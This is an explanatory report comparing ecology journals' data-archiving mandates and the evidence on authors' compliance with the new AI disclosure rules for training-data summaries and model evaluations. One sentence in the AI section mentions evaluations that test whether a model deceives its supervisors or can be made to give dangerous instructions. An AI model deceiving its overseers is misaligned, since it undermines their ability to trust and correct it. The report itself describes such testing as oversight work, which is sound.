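# Do journal data-archiving mandates predict compliance with AI disclosure rules?

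## What journals and AI laws require to be disclosed

Many journals in ecology and evolutionary biology have a data-archiving mandate, which means they publish a paper only if its authors put the data behind it in a public repository. A group of leading journals in the field adopted a mandate together in 2011, and researchers have since checked the archives several times to see how well authors complied. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face disclosure rules too. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a description of their training data, and it also requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess risks. California has one law on training data and another on safety disclosures. Because the AI rules are so new, the journals' record may be a guide to what companies will do. One reading of that record is that authors complied poorly because nobody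 checked, and that AI companies will do the same if nobody checks them.

### The Joint Data Archiving Policy

Before the mandates, an ecologist who wanted another group's data usually had to write and ask, which rarely worked. Bolnick, Vines and Montgomerie (2022), in *Ensuring data and code archive quality*, recall that one of them emailed 120 authors in 2012 for the raw data behind an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools results from many others) and got five replies. Some journals required authors to share data on request, but Whitlock (2011), in *Data archiving in ecology and evolution*, noted that sharing rates stayed low even at those journals. Editors described draining disputes with authors who had published under a clear sharing rule and then refused to share.

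In February 2010 five current and former journal editors announced a different approach. In *Data Archiving*, Whitlock, McPeek and colleagues (2010) argued that their field was losing nearly all of its data because hard drives failed and researchers died or forgot the details needed to understand their files. Other scientists could have used the data to pool results across studies, check for errors, or provide a baseline for population trends decades later. The editors' model was GenBank, the public archive of DNA sequences, whose use had become nearly universal after journals started to require deposits.

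The new rule, the Joint Data Archiving Policy, came into force about a year later, after the journals had first encouraged authors to archive voluntarily. *Data archiving and the JDAP* (Vines, 2011) lists *Molecular Ecology*, *Evolution*, *The American Naturalist*, the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, *Evolutionary Applications* and *Heredity* among the journals starting in January 2011. The British Ecological Society's journals only recommended archiving until 6 January 2014, when they made it compulsory, according to *Data archiving mandate* (Methods in Ecology and Evolution, 2013). *The SORTEE guidelines for data and code quality control* (Pick, Allen and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 20% of ecology and evolution journals had a mandatory policy in 2020 and 41% in 2024.

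The policy is one short paragraph that a journal can copy into its instructions to authors. Under the standard text in Dryad's *Joint Data Archiving Policy (JDAP)*, the journal requires, as a condition of publication, that the data supporting a paper's results "should be archived in an appropriate public archive". According to the 2010 editorial, authors should normally archive one record per individual animal or plant, since averages are of little use for later analysis. They need not archive video or field notebooks. If a researcher filmed animals choosing an arm of a T-shaped maze, for example, the archive should hold the time each animal took, but it need not hold the film. Authors should also add a short document explaining each column, so that a stranger could interpret the file. The policy paragraph does not include this last instruction and states only that data should remain usable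 for decades.

A repository is an online archive that stores files for the long term and gives each dataset a permanent identifier so that others can find and cite it. Dryad, which opened in 2008, takes kinds of data that have no specialised repository like GenBank. Dryad's *Leaders in open data* (2023) describes how many of the people who wrote the policy helped to found Dryad. The policy still lets authors use other public archives.

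Authors mainly worried that a rival would use their data to publish the next paper before they could. The policy therefore allowed embargoes, in which authors deposited the data when the paper appeared and the repository kept the files closed for up to a year. Editors could grant longer embargoes and make exceptions for sensitive information, such as the locations of endangered species. Authors had to archive only the data they had used in the paper, not everything the project had collected. The fear of being scooped seems to have faded. In nearly five years as editor of *The American Naturalist*, Bolnick received only a couple of requests for waivers or embargoes, and he and his co-authors knew of few cases, if any, in which a rival had scooped someone with archived data. Archiving still had other drawbacks. *Public Data Archiving in Ecology and Evolution* (Roche, Kruuk and colleagues, 2015)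 lists the time it takes to prepare files, the lack of credit for doing so, and the worry that others will misread the data.

### Who was expected to check

The policy paragraph does not assign anyone to check compliance. Sholler, Ram and colleagues (2018) studied what ten journals that publish ecology and evolution research did in practice, interviewing 20 editors and staff of journals, publishers and repositories for *Enforcing public data archiving policies in academic publishing*. All ten journals relied on a data availability statement, a sentence in the paper that tells readers where to find its data. Some asked reviewers to confirm that the statement contained a link, or to click on it. The editors said that no journal asked anyone to go through the dataset systematically.

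Editors-in-chief counted on associate editors, and associate editors hoped that reviewers would spot problems, but no editor chose reviewers for their skill with data. In the end everyone trusted the authors. One associate editor explained that "all we check is that data's been deposited". The repositories did not supply the missing checks either. Dryad's staff confirm that files open and that their descriptions are technically correct, but they do not check whether a dataset is accurate or complete (*Publication policies, obligations & warranties*, 2023).

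Every editor told Sholler and colleagues that a journal would refuse to publish a paper whose authors did not archive their data. None could recall a case of this, although three associate editors had held up a paper until its authors supplied a link or agreed on what to release. The threat came between acceptance and publication, when authors have a strong reason to deposit something but little reason to deposit it well.

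This is an enforcement gap, the difference between what a rule requires and what people do when others rarely detect or punish breaches. It is a plausible explanation for the journals' trouble, but there are others. Montgomerie (2020) reviewed the data behind recent papers in *The American Naturalist* and blamed the lack of checks, but also graduate schools for seldom teaching archiving and journals for seldom telling authors what a good archive looks like. Roche and colleagues thought that many omissions were unintended, though they allowed that some authors archive badly on purpose to keep others from using their data. An author who doesn't know how to comply needs help more than policing, so what we should expect checking to achieve depends on the explanation.

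### What AI developers disclose

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a training-data summary, which describes the data used to train the model. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, as a large language model does, and its provider is the company or body that puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes who would benefit from the summaries. Writers, publishers and other rightsholders want to know whether a company trained on their work. People whose personal data may appear in pages scraped from the web also have an interest, as do the authorities that enforce privacy law. Businesses that build products on a model want to judge how varied its training data were, and researchers want to study its limits. Providers object that their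 choice and handling of data are trade secrets, and the Commission compromised by asking for a general account rather than a list of individual works. Providers also have a motive to say little because the Commission wants rightsholders to use the summaries to enforce their rights, often against the same provider that wrote the summary.

An evaluation disclosure is a report, public or to a regulator, of how a developer tested a model for capabilities and risks and what it found. The developer might test whether the model can help someone break into a computer network, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. Safety researchers want to see whether the tests were hard enough to find a problem. Regulators want warning of dangerous abilities before the public encounters them, and businesses choosing between models want to know how each one fails. The demand for these disclosures has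 become more pressing since AI systems began causing real incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November 2026 the European Commission was questioning the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their systems. Developers also have reasons to withhold information. Bad results hurt their business, and a full account of how testers drew dangerous instructions out of a model would help anyone who wants those instructions. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test unreliable.

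AI developers disclose a description of their data or tests, whereas authors under a data-archiving mandate hand over the data itself. An ecologist who doubts a colleague's result can download the data and redo the analysis, but a training-data summary doesn't give readers the data they would need to do the same.

Regulators have powers that no journal has. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has been able to enforce those providers' obligations since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers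 from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Levels of compliance and kinds of check

"Compliance" can mean several things under either kind of rule, and much of the confusion in comparing the rules comes from mixing up these meanings. The lowest level is filing, which means that something has appeared where the rule says it should. An ecologist files by uploading a spreadsheet to Dryad and linking to it in the paper, while an AI provider files by posting a training-data summary on its website.

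A disclosure is complete if it includes everything the rule requires. Bolnick and colleagues describe a case in which a whistleblower told *The American Naturalist* that data files for several papers were missing. The author replied that someone had stolen the laptop that held them, but the journal's policy had required him to archive those files before publication. An AI provider's disclosure would also be incomplete if it named the public datasets the provider had used but left out the websites it had scraped.

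A disclosure is usable if other people can do something with it. Roche and colleagues scored archived datasets separately for completeness and reusability, because a dataset can be complete but unusable. They found tables saved as PDFs, unexplained column headings, and spreadsheets that used cell colour to convey information. Similarly, a musician learns little from an AI company's statement that it trained on publicly available audio, but if the company lists the websites it scraped, she can look for her work on them.

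Finally, a disclosure is accurate if it is true. Bolnick and colleagues mention a prominent animal-behaviour researcher whose archived files contained blocks of numbers that someone had copied and pasted. Anyone could open the files, and they looked like data, but journals retracted many of his papers. A provider's summary would be inaccurate if it denied training on users' conversations when the company's records showed that it had.

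The levels are not quite a ladder. A two-line summary can be accurate as far as it goes and hopelessly incomplete.

The checks correspond roughly to these levels. A presence check confirms that a required document or working link exists, and most of the journals checked little more than that. A completeness check confirms that a disclosure contains everything the rule requires. *The American Naturalist* introduced one in 2021, when its data editors began comparing the data mentioned in each accepted manuscript with the files in its archive, which takes about 45 minutes per paper. Usability has no separate check, but someone who opens the files to check completeness will tend to notice if they make no sense.

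An accuracy check tests a disclosure against the underlying facts, for instance by rerunning an analysis or inspecting records, so its scope depends on which facts the checker can access. The guidelines by Pick and colleagues, written for data editors at ecology and evolution journals, divide the work into six stages. In the early stages, the editor checks whether the data and code are in a proper archive and match the manuscript. In the last two, the editor runs the code and checks whether it reproduces the published results. A successful rerun shows that the results follow from the data, but not that the data were actually collected. Pick and colleagues say that data editors do not verify the data themselves and will rarely detect fraud. Checks on AI providers are similarly limited. Under the European Commission's notice, the AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the summary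 correctly, but it will not check whether the provider trained on any specific work.

It also matters who checks a disclosure. Verification is independent when someone who neither wrote the disclosure nor depends on its author checks it for completeness or accuracy. A journal's data editor fits that description reasonably well, unlike a consultant whose next contract depends on the AI company under review.

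### What "predict" could mean

Roche and colleagues found that 56% of the datasets they examined were incomplete. The strongest prediction from this would be that about half of AI companies' summaries will be incomplete too. That assumes the two kinds of rule are about equally hard to obey and that compliance with both is scored on a similar scale. There are also far fewer AI providers than ecologists, so one company's decision can noticeably change the AI figure.

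A more modest claim is that levels of compliance will fall in the same order for AI companies as for ecologists, even if the percentages differ. Most ecologists filed something, and their datasets tended to score higher for completeness than for reusability. If AI companies follow the same pattern, nearly all will publish a document, fewer will include everything the rule requires, and fewer still will publish something a rightsholder or researcher can use. The claim would be wrong if many companies published nothing while the rest were thorough.

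"Predict" could also refer to the effect of checking, meaning that if authors archived better once journals checked, companies will disclose better once regulators or auditors check. The argument that journal compliance stayed low because nobody checked is of this kind. Supporting this claim about checking takes evidence from before and after checking began, for both journals and AI companies. Similar percentages or a similar order of failure would not be enough, because the same shortfall can have different causes. An ecologist who never learned to label columns will probably improve after one email from a data editor, but a company that left out a dataset on its lawyers' advice may not, unless it expects the fine to exceed the cost of a lawsuit. The evidence for each of these claims therefore has to be assessed separately.

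## How often ecology authors archived their data, and how well

Most ecologists who publish under a data-archiving mandate archive something, but many of their datasets are incomplete or hard to use. Archiving rose steeply when journals began to require it. The quality of the datasets was poor at first and has improved slowly, if at all. The common summary that compliance "stayed low" doesn't separate how often ecologists archived data from how well they did it.

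### How many authors filed their data

Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of the Joint Data Archiving Policy, then new, in *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*. They looked only at papers that used STRUCTURE, a program that sorts animals or plants into genetic groups. Every such paper rests on a table of genotypes, which is easy to upload, so differences between journals would not simply reflect how messy the authors' data were. The team found 229 papers from 2011 and 2012 in 12 journals and searched online for each paper's table. Four journals had no archiving policy, four recommended archiving, and four had adopted the mandate. Two of those with the mandate also required a data availability statement.

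| Journal's policy | Papers | Papers with data online |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 89 | 3 (3%) |
| Archiving recommended | 89 | 10 (11%) |
| Archiving mandatory, no data availability statement | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| Archiving mandatory, with data availability statement | 35 | 34 (97%) |

Overall, authors shared their data for 78% of papers under a mandate and 7% of papers where sharing was optional. Recommending data sharing achieved very little. *PLoS One* set out its data-sharing policy in more than 1,000 words, but only 6 of its 51 papers had data online.

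Vines and colleagues reported that the odds of finding data were 974 times higher under the strictest rule, a mandate with a data availability statement, than under no policy. The odds are the number of papers with data divided by the number without, which was 34 to 1 under the strictest rule and 3 to 86 under no policy. The percentage of papers with data was only about 29 times higher. The estimate of 974 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 98 to about 9,699. One more missing dataset would have roughly halved the odds under the strictest rule.

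The journals that adopted the mandate were prestigious, so their authors may already have been more inclined to share data. Vines and colleagues tested this in the preprint of their paper by looking at articles from 2010. In three of the four journals, none of the 27 eligible papers from that year had archived data, although the journals' impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite them) were about the same as in 2011. Under the mandate, 13 of 23 papers in the same three journals had archived data. It's hard to see what besides the mandate could have caused such an abrupt change.

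The 78% depends heavily on the fourth journal, *Molecular Ecology*, where Vines worked in the editorial office. It supplied 27 of the 40 papers with data, and without it the rate under a mandate would have been 57%. Since only two journals required a data availability statement, we can't tell whether the statement made the difference or those two editorial offices were more careful.

Geneticists were also used to archiving because of GenBank, so they may have been quicker to comply than other ecologists. Belkhir, Smadja and colleagues (2025) sampled much more broadly for *An overview of open science in eco-evo research and the publisher effect*. They read five recent articles, nearly all from 2024, from each of 110 journals drawn largely at random. Of the 487 articles that used data other than newly generated genomic or similar molecular data, 32% shared all of that data and another 17% shared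 some. In journals that required sharing, 53% of articles shared all of it, compared with 21% in other journals. Sharing was much more common for the new molecular data, at 72%.

The gap between 53% and 21% is far smaller than the one Vines and colleagues found, partly because Belkhir and colleagues applied a stricter standard. For example, they counted a large table in a PDF as only partly shared. Their sample also included many journals outside the small group that had pioneered the mandate. The publisher mattered more than the wording of the rule. Journals owned by Frontiers Media had the strictest requirements on the team's scale, yet only about a quarter of their articles shared data or code. Cambridge University Press journals had looser requirements, but 70% of their articles did. Belkhir and colleagues concluded that publishers differ in how seriously their journals enforce the rules.

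Of 246 articles that shared no data, 98 gave no reason and 88 said the data were available on request. Another eight gave a broken or useless link. Only 15 said the data were private, mostly for ethical reasons, so confidentiality accounts for little of the shortfall.

The highest archiving rate in a large sample comes from the British Ecological Society's seven journals, which have required data archiving since 2014 or since they were founded. In two days, 145 volunteers checked 1,861 papers published between 2017 and 2024 for Cooper's *Data- and code-archiving in the British Ecological Society journals* (2026). Of the 1,735 papers that used data, 97% had archived it, and the volunteers could open the files in 91% of those archives. Journal staff check for an archive before publication, which probably helps. The volunteers relied on the data availability statement to decide whether a paper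 had used data, so they may have missed some authors who should have archived data and didn't.

At journals with a mandate, authors have therefore archived data for anywhere from about half to nearly all papers. Even the lowest of these rates is well above those at journals without a mandate.

### Sharing code

Authors complied much less when journals asked for the code they had written to analyse their data. Without that code, a reader trying to reproduce a result has to guess at steps the paper describes only briefly. For *Low availability of code in ecology*, Culina, van den Berg and colleagues (2020) sampled 346 articles from 14 journals that required or encouraged authors to share code. Only 27% of the articles came with any code, and the rate at individual journals ranged from 7% to 53%. At the same journals, 79% of the articles that used data shared at least some of it.

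In *Code-sharing policies are associated with increased reproducibility potential of ecological findings*, Sánchez-Tójar, Bezine and colleagues (2025) then looked at journals with no code policy. They used the same years and nearly the same method, and found code for 15 of 314 articles, or 4.8%. The rate at journals with a policy was more than five times as high, although most authors there still ignored the policy. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues warn that the two groups of journals may have differed in other ways. Journals with a code policy were more likely to have a data policy too, and they may have been more prestigious or published a different kind of research.

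It made little difference whether a journal required code or only encouraged it. Code sharing averaged 23% at journals that required it and about 30% at journals that encouraged it, whereas Vines and colleagues had found a large gap between journals that required data archiving and those that recommended it. Culina and colleagues often could not easily tell from a journal's instructions whether code was required or only encouraged, and authors presumably had the same trouble.

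The British Ecological Society's journals show a similar split between data and code. Cooper found that 35% of the papers that used code had archived it. The figure was 89% at *Methods in Ecology and Evolution*, which often publishes new software, and between 19% and 34% at the other six journals. The society requires code only for simulations, new applications and non-standard analyses, so an author who ran an ordinary statistical test could leave the code unarchived without breaking the rules, and these percentages are not pure compliance rates.

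Code-sharing rates are evidence against the argument that compliance depends only on checking. Authors at the journals that Culina and colleagues sampled shared data about three times as often as code, and it seems unlikely that editors checked data three times as hard. Weaker rules for code may explain some of the gap. *From policy to practice* (Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2025) reported that 38.2% of 275 journals required data-sharing and 26.9% required code-sharing. Authors may also find code harder to share, because many ecologists have little training in programming and worry that others will think their scripts clumsy or find a mistake in them.

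### How complete and usable the files were

We can learn little from the filing rates about what is in the files. Roche and colleagues examined 100 datasets archived in Dryad in 2012 and 2013. The datasets came from seven journals with strong archiving policies, including *Nature*, *Science* and specialist journals such as *Evolution*. The team left out molecular studies because earlier researchers had looked at genetic data and archiving was newer to the rest of the field. They scored each dataset from 1 to 5 on two scales.

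| Score | Completeness | Reusability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All the data, with a legend explaining columns, abbreviations and units | Raw data in an open format such as CSV, with labels that make sense without the paper |
| 4 | All the data, but readers need the paper to understand the labels | Raw data in an open format with labels that need the paper, or in a format such as Excel with labels that don't |
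| 3 | A small part missing, such as the data for a supporting analysis | Raw data in a format such as Excel, with labels that need the paper |
| 2 | Data for the main analyses missing or impossible to interpret, or only averages archived | Raw data that a person can read but a computer can't, such as a table in a PDF |
| 1 | No data, the wrong data, or data that make no sense | Data that make no sense, or processed data without the raw data |

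The team counted a dataset as complete only if it scored 4 or 5, and 56% fell short. Authors had archived 64% of the datasets in a way that partly or fully prevented reuse.

Both results depend on the cut-offs the team chose. Almost 40% of the incomplete datasets scored 3, meaning they lacked only a little. About a third of all the datasets had a serious gap, such as missing data for the main analysis. The cut-off for reusability was stricter still. An Excel sheet of raw data that anyone could follow with the paper open scored 3 and counted among the 64%, although most ecologists could work with such a file. The mandate also did not explicitly require authors to make their data easy to reuse, so a low reusability score was not always a breach.

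The scoring was lenient in other respects. Roche and colleagues judged completeness by comparing the files with the paper and didn't rerun the analyses, so some datasets that looked complete would probably have failed to reproduce the published results. The sample also included only papers whose authors had archived something, so the results don't cover authors who archived nothing.

Seven years later, Roche, Berberi and colleagues (2022) used the same two scales in a larger study, *Slow improvement to the archiving quality of open datasets*, which covered 362 datasets from 97 journals. They started by selecting 100 principal investigators (the professors who run research groups) in biology departments at leading Canadian universities, rather than selecting journals. They found that 56.4% of the datasets were complete and 45.9% were reusable, compared with 44% and 36% in the earlier study.

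The apparent gain of about ten percentage points in completeness may come from a change in whose data the team examined, because the two samples were quite different. Within the newer sample, which covered papers from 2013 to 2019, later datasets were slightly more reusable but no more complete than earlier ones.

Roche and colleagues found that datasets from journals with a mandate were no more complete or reusable than those from journals where archiving was optional. Canada suited this test because its main research funders did not yet require open data, so funders' rules could not be mistaken for an effect of the journals' rules. They concluded that policies alone do little to improve data quality.

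However, where archiving was optional, the team could score only the work of volunteers, who may take more care than people who are required to archive. If so, a mandate could have improved some authors' work while bringing in others who did the minimum, leaving the average almost unchanged. The study cannot separate these effects, but it does show that requiring data was not enough to bring most datasets up to standard.

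The investigator was the best predictor of archiving quality. Differences between investigators explained 27.8% of the variation in completeness and 22.0% of the variation in reusability, so two datasets from the same investigator were only somewhat more alike than two from different investigators. A few investigators consistently archived well or badly, but most were inconsistent. The team suspected that this was because students and junior researchers often prepare the files.

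The British Ecological Society's journals did better here too. Cooper's volunteers scored 69% of the datasets as complete on a four-point scale, although about a third of the archives had no README, the document explaining what the files contain. Cooper describes the completeness scores as informed judgements, since nobody reran the analyses. The 69% is not directly comparable with the figures from Roche and colleagues, because many more people did the scoring, on a different scale.

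### Whether open data led to more corrections

None of these surveys measured accuracy. One indirect test is whether open data led to more corrections and retractions, since some readers who can download the data behind a paper should find mistakes. Berberi and Roche (2022) tested this in *No evidence that mandatory open data policies increase error correction*. They collected the data policies of 199 ecology and evolution journals and found no detectable link between requiring data and either corrections or retractions. In an opinion piece about the study, *The Promise and Plight of Open Data*, they add that the result held after accounting for the number of papers each journal published and the delay before a new policy affected published work.

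They blame the poor state of the archives, the lack of code, and the stigma of a retraction, which many scientists associate with fraud. A reader who suspects a mistake has to make sense of the files, reconstruct the analysis and then persuade a journal to act, and might give up at any of these steps.

Chen and colleagues replied in *On open science, error correction and the imperfect scientist* (2025), published by SORTEE, a society that promotes open research in ecology and evolution. They argue that open data and code help to reduce mistakes, so mandates could be preventing errors. An author who knows that strangers will see the spreadsheet may check it again, and a co-author or reviewer may spot a mistake before the paper appears. Berberi and Roche counted only corrections made after publication, so they would have missed errors that were prevented or caught earlier.

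In their published reply, Berberi and Roche accept that this could happen but point out that corrections should then have become rarer, and they hadn't. Mandates could in principle have prevented as many errors as they exposed, leaving the number of corrections unchanged. Berberi and Roche think this unlikely because most journals ask for data only at publication, after peer review. Some authors also ignore the rule. *Behavioral Ecology* began to require open data in 2016, yet an estimated 32% of its empirical studies over roughly the next five years had no public dataset.

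Berberi and Roche make the stronger case in this exchange, but their result is weaker than it sounds. Journals retract so few papers that a modest change in the rate would be hard to detect even across 199 journals, though a large effect looks unlikely. That matters for any disclosure rule whose supporters expect outside readers to find errors, because publishing the material doesn't ensure that anyone will check it.

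### What the figures come to together

Suppose that 78% of authors under a mandate file their data, as in the study by Vines and colleagues, and that 56.4% of filed datasets are complete, as in the later study by Roche and colleagues. Out of 100 papers, 44 would then have a complete dataset (0.78 × 0.564 ≈ 0.44), 34 would have an incomplete one, and 22 would have none. The compliance rate would be 78% if all filed datasets counted, but 44% if only complete ones did.

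The 44% is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different populations. Vines and colleagues looked for genotype tables in four journals just after the mandate began. Roche and colleagues followed Canadian professors across 97 journals, many without a mandate, and left out researchers who worked mainly in genetics. Multiplying the percentages assumes that both groups would have produced complete datasets equally often, which nobody has checked.

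Surveys that measured both how often and how well authors archived data, using the same papers, give a better idea of the range. In the British Ecological Society's journals, volunteers scored the dataset as complete for roughly two-thirds of the papers that used data. The share is much lower when code is also required. Culina and colleagues found that only 21% of the articles they surveyed came with what seemed to be all the data and code.

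By the same arithmetic, a mandate can be worth having even if it doesn't improve the quality of each dataset. Where archiving was optional, 7% of authors archived their data, and if 56.4% of their datasets were complete, only 4 papers in 100 would have a complete dataset. The mandate would raise that to 44 by getting more authors to archive. That increase is the main reason to reject the claim that compliance stayed low. Critics are right that many of the archives are poor, but most papers had no archive before the mandate.

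### Why authors archive badly

Missing checks are one explanation for the poor archives, and researchers have offered several others. *Why don't we share data and code?* (Gomes, Pottier and colleagues, 2022), which came out of a workshop of biologists, groups 12 barriers under not knowing how to share, worrying about what others will do with the material, and having little to gain.

Lack of knowledge is the explanation with the most evidence. Gomes and colleagues cite a survey of biologists in which 46% did not know how to organise data so that others could use it, and 33% said that not knowing which repository to use was a barrier. This fits the many small omissions in the 2015 study, whose authors admitted to mistakes in their own past archives. It also fits the finding that professors who had started publishing more recently shared slightly more reusable data, since they were more likely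 to have come across training in data management. And if whichever student is available prepares the files, we would expect a professor's datasets to vary as much as they did.

Authors also complain about how long archiving takes. A field biologist may need days to turn years of notes into a spreadsheet that a stranger could follow. But Roche and colleagues compared the number and size of the files and found no sign that large, complicated datasets were archived worse than simple ones, as they should have been if time were the main obstacle. People seem to struggle even with simple datasets, which suggests that time isn't the whole explanation, although an author in a hurry can also leave the labels off a small spreadsheet.

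The lack of reward makes the time spent archiving harder to justify. Roche, Lanfear and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Troubleshooting Public Data Archiving* that the benefits go largely to the scientific community, while individual researchers decide whether to archive. An ecologist who spends a week on a clear README helps people she may never meet, but a hiring committee is more likely to notice another paper than the README. This disincentive may be weaker than it looks, though. Soeharjono and Roche (2021) surveyed 140 Canadian professors for *Reported individual costs and benefits of sharing open data*, and more of them reported benefits from sharing than costs.

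Fear of being scooped probably explains less, since few authors asked for embargoes. Many people who have not archived their data will also share it when asked. Vines and colleagues emailed requests for the data behind 57 papers in two journals that did not require archiving. They received 34 datasets, on average within about eight days, and got no reply for 29% of the papers. Most of these authors were evidently not trying to keep their data secret. Some may still have worried about strangers using archived data, because a private request is less threatening: the author learns who wants the data and can ask why.

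Judging from consistently low scores, Roche and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the professors they studied might archive badly on purpose, or at least not care. They had no direct evidence of motive, and a professor who never learned to archive would have had the same scores.

All of these explanations are compatible with the claim that authors archived badly because nobody checked. An editor who opened the file could send back a poor dataset whether it came from a student who didn't know how to label columns or a professor who couldn't be bothered. The finding that journal policy had no effect on quality doesn't settle whether the lack of checking was to blame, because it compares journals with and without a rule, and hardly any in either group looked inside the files.

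## What changed when journals checked

Some journals have since begun to check what authors archive, and the archives improved, often by a lot. But most of these journals also introduced a stricter rule at about the same time, and a stricter rule can change what authors do even if nobody enforces it.

### Rules that readers interpret differently

Checking compliance requires a clear rule, and many journals don't have one. For *From policy to practice*, 36 researchers read the data and code policies of 275 journals that publish ecology and evolution papers. Three of them read each policy separately, and they often disagreed about how strict it was (whether the journal required sharing or only encouraged it, for example) and whether authors had to share during peer review or only after acceptance.

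| What the readers had to decide | All three agreed | Two agreed | All three differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strict the data policy is | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| When authors must share data | 26% | 61% | 13% |
| How strict the code policy is | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| When authors must share code | 33% | 52% | 16% |

Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.56 for the strictness of data policies but only 0.26 for their timing.

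Vague wording is probably the cause. Some journals asked for "novel code" without explaining what counted as novel, or for data "whenever possible". An author who shares nothing under such a policy may believe she has complied, and an editor would struggle to prove that she hasn't. The readers rated data policies 3.5 out of 5 for clarity on average and code policies only 2.6, which may be one reason authors share less code.

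Reviewers can check only the files they receive, and about 23% of the journals required data during peer review. That count is generous because it includes 31 Elsevier journals whose policy doesn't specify a time. Without them, the figure is about 11%. The team recommended that journals state exactly what authors must deposit and when, check at least that the links are there, say what happens if they are missing, and publish their compliance rates.

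### More sharing but less compliance at *Ecology Letters*

Compliance rates can mislead when the rule changes. In 2021, *Ecology Letters* asked authors to submit a data availability statement with their paper, but the statement could promise a link later. By 2023, the journal asked for a link to the data and code at submission. *From policy to practice* uses the journal's submission records for three months of each year.

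| | June–August 2021 | September–November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the journal required at submission | A data availability statement, with or without a link | A link to data and code |
| Submissions in the sample | 201 | 291 |
| Followed the rule of the day | 134 (66.7%) | 124 (42.6%) |
| Included a link to data or code | 34 (16.9%) | 124 (42.6%) |

Compliance fell even though authors were two and a half times as likely to provide a link, because the journal had raised its standard faster than authors changed their habits. If we apply the 2023 rule to both years, compliance rose from at most 16.9% to 42.6%. The drop therefore doesn't show that authors had become less cooperative, and comparing two journals or two laws by their compliance rates can mislead in the same way.

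The journal had no compliance information for 79 papers that editors rejected before peer review, so the 2021 figures leave them out, whereas the 2023 figures appear to cover every submission. If data sharing is more common for stronger papers, the real increase was larger than these figures show. Sharing was also becoming more common across the field, which would have produced some increase even under the old rule.

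These figures provide little evidence about the effect of checking, however, because the team counted links in first submissions, before an editor could ask for one. The increase therefore mostly reflects the stricter rule, though some authors may have added links because they had heard that the journal's managing editors began enforcing it systematically in August 2023. More than half of the authors still submitted without a link.

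### What 96.5% means at *Proceedings B*

*Proceedings of the Royal Society B* has required data at submission since about 2017. Its editors send back papers without data, and authors are warned of this on the submission form. Between March 2023 and February 2024 the journal received 2,000 research papers that used data, and 96.5% of them appeared to come with a link or an uploaded file. Many of the others were genetic studies that gave only accession numbers for sequences in public archives such as GenBank, and the journal accepts these numbers.

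The 96.5% leaves out submissions that editors sent back. An author who forgot the data and added a link after getting the paper back counts as a success, and one who gave up and went to another journal isn't counted at all. The 42.6% at *Ecology Letters*, by contrast, covers only first attempts. The 96.5% therefore shows that hardly any paper gets past the editors without a link, but not how many authors would have provided one unprompted.

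It also measures only whether files were present. The team classified what authors had typed into the form and didn't check whether the files were complete. Among the papers that came with something, about 75% appeared to include data but only 33% code, and 22% of the answers were too unclear to classify. The journal's policy covers both, but the form asked only about data, so authors may have overlooked the code. However, authors at other journals also share less code than data.

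In the preprint abstract of *From policy to practice*, the team wrote that enforcement had "led to very high compliance rates". But in the published version, they acknowledged that they had no figures from before the mandate and had probably overestimated the effect of the policy itself, because editors had already filtered the submissions.

### Data editors

Data editors, who compare the archived files with the paper, are still rare. Ivimey-Cook, who led the survey of policies, counted seven journals in ecology and evolution that have them. *Ecology Letters* introduced them in 2023 (Thrall, Chase and colleagues, 2023, *From raw data to publication*).

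*The American Naturalist* had started checking archives two years earlier. Its data editors use a program called DataSeer to list every mention of data or code in a manuscript, then write to the authors about anything missing or unclear in the archive. Authors must fix any weaknesses before final acceptance (The American Naturalist, 2022), which gives editors leverage. Bolnick and colleagues describe a paper that was published with an incomplete archive, and getting the missing information added took a year of emails.

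By the end of 2021 the data editors had reviewed archives for 63 papers, all submitted before the journal appointed anyone to check. Montgomerie, who led the team, rated each archive from 1 (almost useless) to 5 (complete and informative). Few were very good. Explanatory documents were missing or uninformative, raw data were absent, and some links didn't work. The ratings are a useful baseline. Bolnick and colleagues hoped that archives would improve, but they had no ratings yet for authors who knew about the checks.

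The same journal began to require code in January 2022, but Montgomerie (2022), in *The cases for and against archiving code*, estimated that about 80% of its authors had already been archiving code by the time their papers appeared. That is three times the rate Culina and colleagues found across 14 journals with code policies. The journal had strongly encouraged code sharing for several years, and its authors may also be unusually committed to it.

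Data editors at *The American Naturalist* see only papers that the journal is likely to publish, about 20% to 25% of submissions, because checking every submission would take too many people. Data editors at the American Astronomical Society's journals review more than 85% of submitted manuscripts, and authors get the data editors' comments with the first peer reviews, according to Dryad's *The importance of the Data Editor* (2026).

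### A strict rule with little checking at *Cognition*

By contrast, the psychology journal *Cognition* introduced a demanding rule without consistent checks. From March 2015, it required authors to make their data public in a reusable form. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues, 2018) compared 417 articles submitted before that date with 174 submitted after it. The share of articles stating that their data were available rose from 25% to 78%. The team then opened the files and counted a dataset as reusable if it was accessible, complete and understandable. Among datasets reported as available, the reusable share rose from 22% to 62%. Among all articles, the share with reusable data rose from 6% to 49%.

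More psychologists were sharing data each year anyway, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the policy's effect. Hardwicke and colleagues instead used an interrupted time series, fitting one trend to the articles before the policy and another to those after it, then looking for a jump at the date the policy began. An article submitted just after the change was about 1.5 times as likely to report available data as one submitted just before (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.90), and the upward trend then became steeper.

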